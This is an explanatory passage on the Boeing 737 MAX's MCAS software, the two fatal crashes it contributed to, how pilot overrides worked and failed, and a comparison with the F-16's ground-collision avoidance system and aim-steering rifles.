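The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines changed how the plane handled when the nose was high. MCAS acted when a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

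Each MCAS activation could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. Boeing had planned a limit of 0.6 degrees but raised it during flight testing. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. Two full activations without correction would have moved the tail 5 degrees.

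On 29 October 2018, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, causing the aircraft's automated MCAS software to push the nose down repeatedly. Indonesian investigators found that the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

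A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they used two cut-out switches to disconnect the motor moving the tail, and landed safely. An override therefore existed and worked. But Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, so neither crew knew what was moving the tail. Only the crew who survived recognised that the cut-out switches could stop the movement.

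The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did use the switches when another sensor failed on 10 March 2019. However, the switches also disabled the electric control that the pilots needed to undo what MCAS had already done. The tail could also be moved by turning a wheel, but at the aircraft's high speed the air pressed on the tail so hard that the pilots couldn't turn the wheel. The crew restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the total from the two crashes to 346.

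The US National Transportation Safety Board and Ethiopian investigators disagreed about how much the Ethiopian crew's actions contributed to the crash. The Board argued that the Ethiopian investigators' final report didn't adequately cover those actions, including the crew's failure to control the aircraft's speed. But Boeing's design demanded a lot of pilots. According to a 2020 report by a US House committee, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

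Boeing had also removed an override that pilots would use without thinking. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic system from moving the tail to push the nose down. That feature would have defeated MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling back. Without it, pulling back, the pilots' strongest signal that they disagreed, had no effect on MCAS even when the sensor was wrong.

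### Design differences between the aircraft systems

The F-16's system and the original MCAS both took control from a pilot to prevent a dangerous manoeuvre. Almost every other design choice differed.

| Design choice | F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Just before a crash becomes unavoidable | Whenever one sensor shows the nose too high, with the flaps up and autopilot off |
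| How it treats doubtful data | Leaves the aircraft alone | Acts on a faulty reading as if it were correct |
| How long it acts | One recovery, then returns control | Repeatedly, as long as the reading stays high |
| How the pilot overrides it | From the control stick | Briefly with switches on the control wheel, or lastingly with separate cut-out switches |
| What overriding it costs | The protection against a crash | With the cut-out switches, the electric control of the tail |

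Boeing's revised version, which US regulators approved in November 2020, adopts several of the F-16 system's principles. It compares both sensors and shuts itself off if they differ too much. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can't move the tail further than the pilots can counter with the control column alone. Comparing the sensors addresses the fault that caused the crashes. The other two changes also protect against faults nobody has foreseen, because they limit the harm any wrong activation can do.

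Fire-control designers could copy these limits by having an aim-steering rifle make only small corrections, and stop correcting when its tracking data are doubtful. But limiting the size of corrections helps less with a gun than with an aircraft, because a shooter can't undo a shot the way a pilot can recover from a small unwanted movement.

Pilots almost never want to hit the ground, so the designers of the F-16's system could safely assume that a pilot about to do so had made a mistake or lost consciousness, though they still had to allow for pilots who wanted to fly very close to the ground. Designers of an aiming system can't safely assume that a shooter whose aim is off has made a mistake, because some misses are deliberate.
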